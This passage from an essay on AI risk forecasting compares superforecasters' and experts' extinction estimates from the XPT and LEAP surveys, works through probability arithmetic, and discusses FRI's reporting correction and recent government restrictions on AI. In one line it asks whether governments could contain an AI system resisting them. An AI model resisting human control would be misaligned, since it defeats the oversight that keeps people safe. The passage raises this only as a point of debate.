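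Faster progress should also raise the risk by the forecasters' own lights. In the survey after the XPT, the median superforecaster put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.225%, and at 1% if artificial general intelligence arrived by 2070. They gave that arrival a 13% chance. Treating these medians as one person's beliefs, the risk without such AI must be about 0.11%:

0.13 × 1% + 0.87 × 0.11% ≈ 0.225%

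Now suppose that this person has seen the last four years and raises the 13% to 60%:

0.6 × 1% + 0.4 × 0.11% ≈ 0.64%

The estimate almost triples, but even certainty that powerful AI was coming would raise it only to 1%. Someone who thinks the risk is 25% disagrees with the superforecasters mainly about what happens after such AI exists, which benchmark results can't settle.

LEAP's experts also think faster AI progress is more dangerous. FRI asked them to imagine two scenarios for 2030: slow progress, in which AI is still a capable assistant to human workers, and rapid progress, in which it matches or surpasses the best people at both mental and physical work. Their median chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 was 2% in the slow scenario and 10% in the rapid one. Their overall estimate is 5%, so learning for certain that progress will be rapid would double it. They said the risk is higher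 because rapid progress leaves governments and societies less time to adapt.

Some readers complained that even the slow scenario assumes a lot of progress, including household robots that can load a dishwasher. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) also had to correct how it first reported the answers. It asked panelists what share of the panel would pick each scenario as the best match for 2030, but presented the average share as the probability of that scenario. These aren't the same, since you can be certain that a quarter of the panel will pick a scenario without thinking it has a 25% chance of happening. According to a note on FRI's *Introducing LEAP*, a critic called titotal explained the error and FRI revised its wording. The correction affects the reported likelihood of the rapid scenario, but not how dangerous the experts think that scenario would be.

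The 2023 project supports the view that the two skills are separate. Its skeptics were as confident as the concerned group that powerful AI would arrive by 2100, and they gave better odds on the mathematics, but they thought catastrophe was far less likely.

Events have also partly borne out another of the skeptics' predictions, that people would act to restrain AI. Anthropic had already chosen to hold back its Mythos model before LEAP's survey in May and June 2026. Two days after the survey closed, the US government used export controls to suspend foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models that were already public. Experts and superforecasters both now give a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU will restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. This evidence makes it harder to claim that nobody will react until it is too late, though it doesn't prove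 that governments could contain a system that was resisting them.

The misses are a good reason to ignore superforecasters who are relaxed about AI because they don't expect it to amount to much, but a much weaker reason to ignore those who expect it to be enormously capable and think people will keep control of it anyway. A group's median risk estimate reflects both kinds of forecaster, so it probably should have risen by more than a fifth in four years. Based on the arithmetic above, it could reasonably have doubled or tripled, though it would still be far below the estimates of the people who are most worried.

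### Accuracy over decades

All these scores cover at most four years. There is very little evidence for longer periods. The best comes from Tetlock and colleagues, who checked, up to 25 years later, predictions made in 1988 and 1997 about which countries would acquire nuclear weapons and which borders would change. Specialists beat generalists on nuclear weapons but not on borders, and accuracy declined faster on borders.

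This slightly weakens the case for relying on generalists, because on one of the two topics knowledge of the subject still helped decades later. But the researchers had chosen variables that change slowly, to give long-range forecasting a fair chance, and AI has lately changed quickly. Alexander thinks the important open question about AI forecasters is how their skill declines as the questions become less like ordinary ones, and nobody has answered it for human forecasters either.

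A forecast that something will take decades can fail as soon as next year. The AI researchers who expected a great mathematical result around 2054, for example, learned well before then that they were wrong. But a forecast that AI won't cause a catastrophe this century can only fail if the catastrophe happens.

The next large set of XPT questions resolves in 2030. One is whether Nick Bostrom, the philosopher whose writing did much to draw attention to AI risk, will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and domain experts 9%. The result will favour the experts by a factor of nine if he does, and the superforecasters by a factor of about 1.09 (0.99/0.91) if he doesn't.
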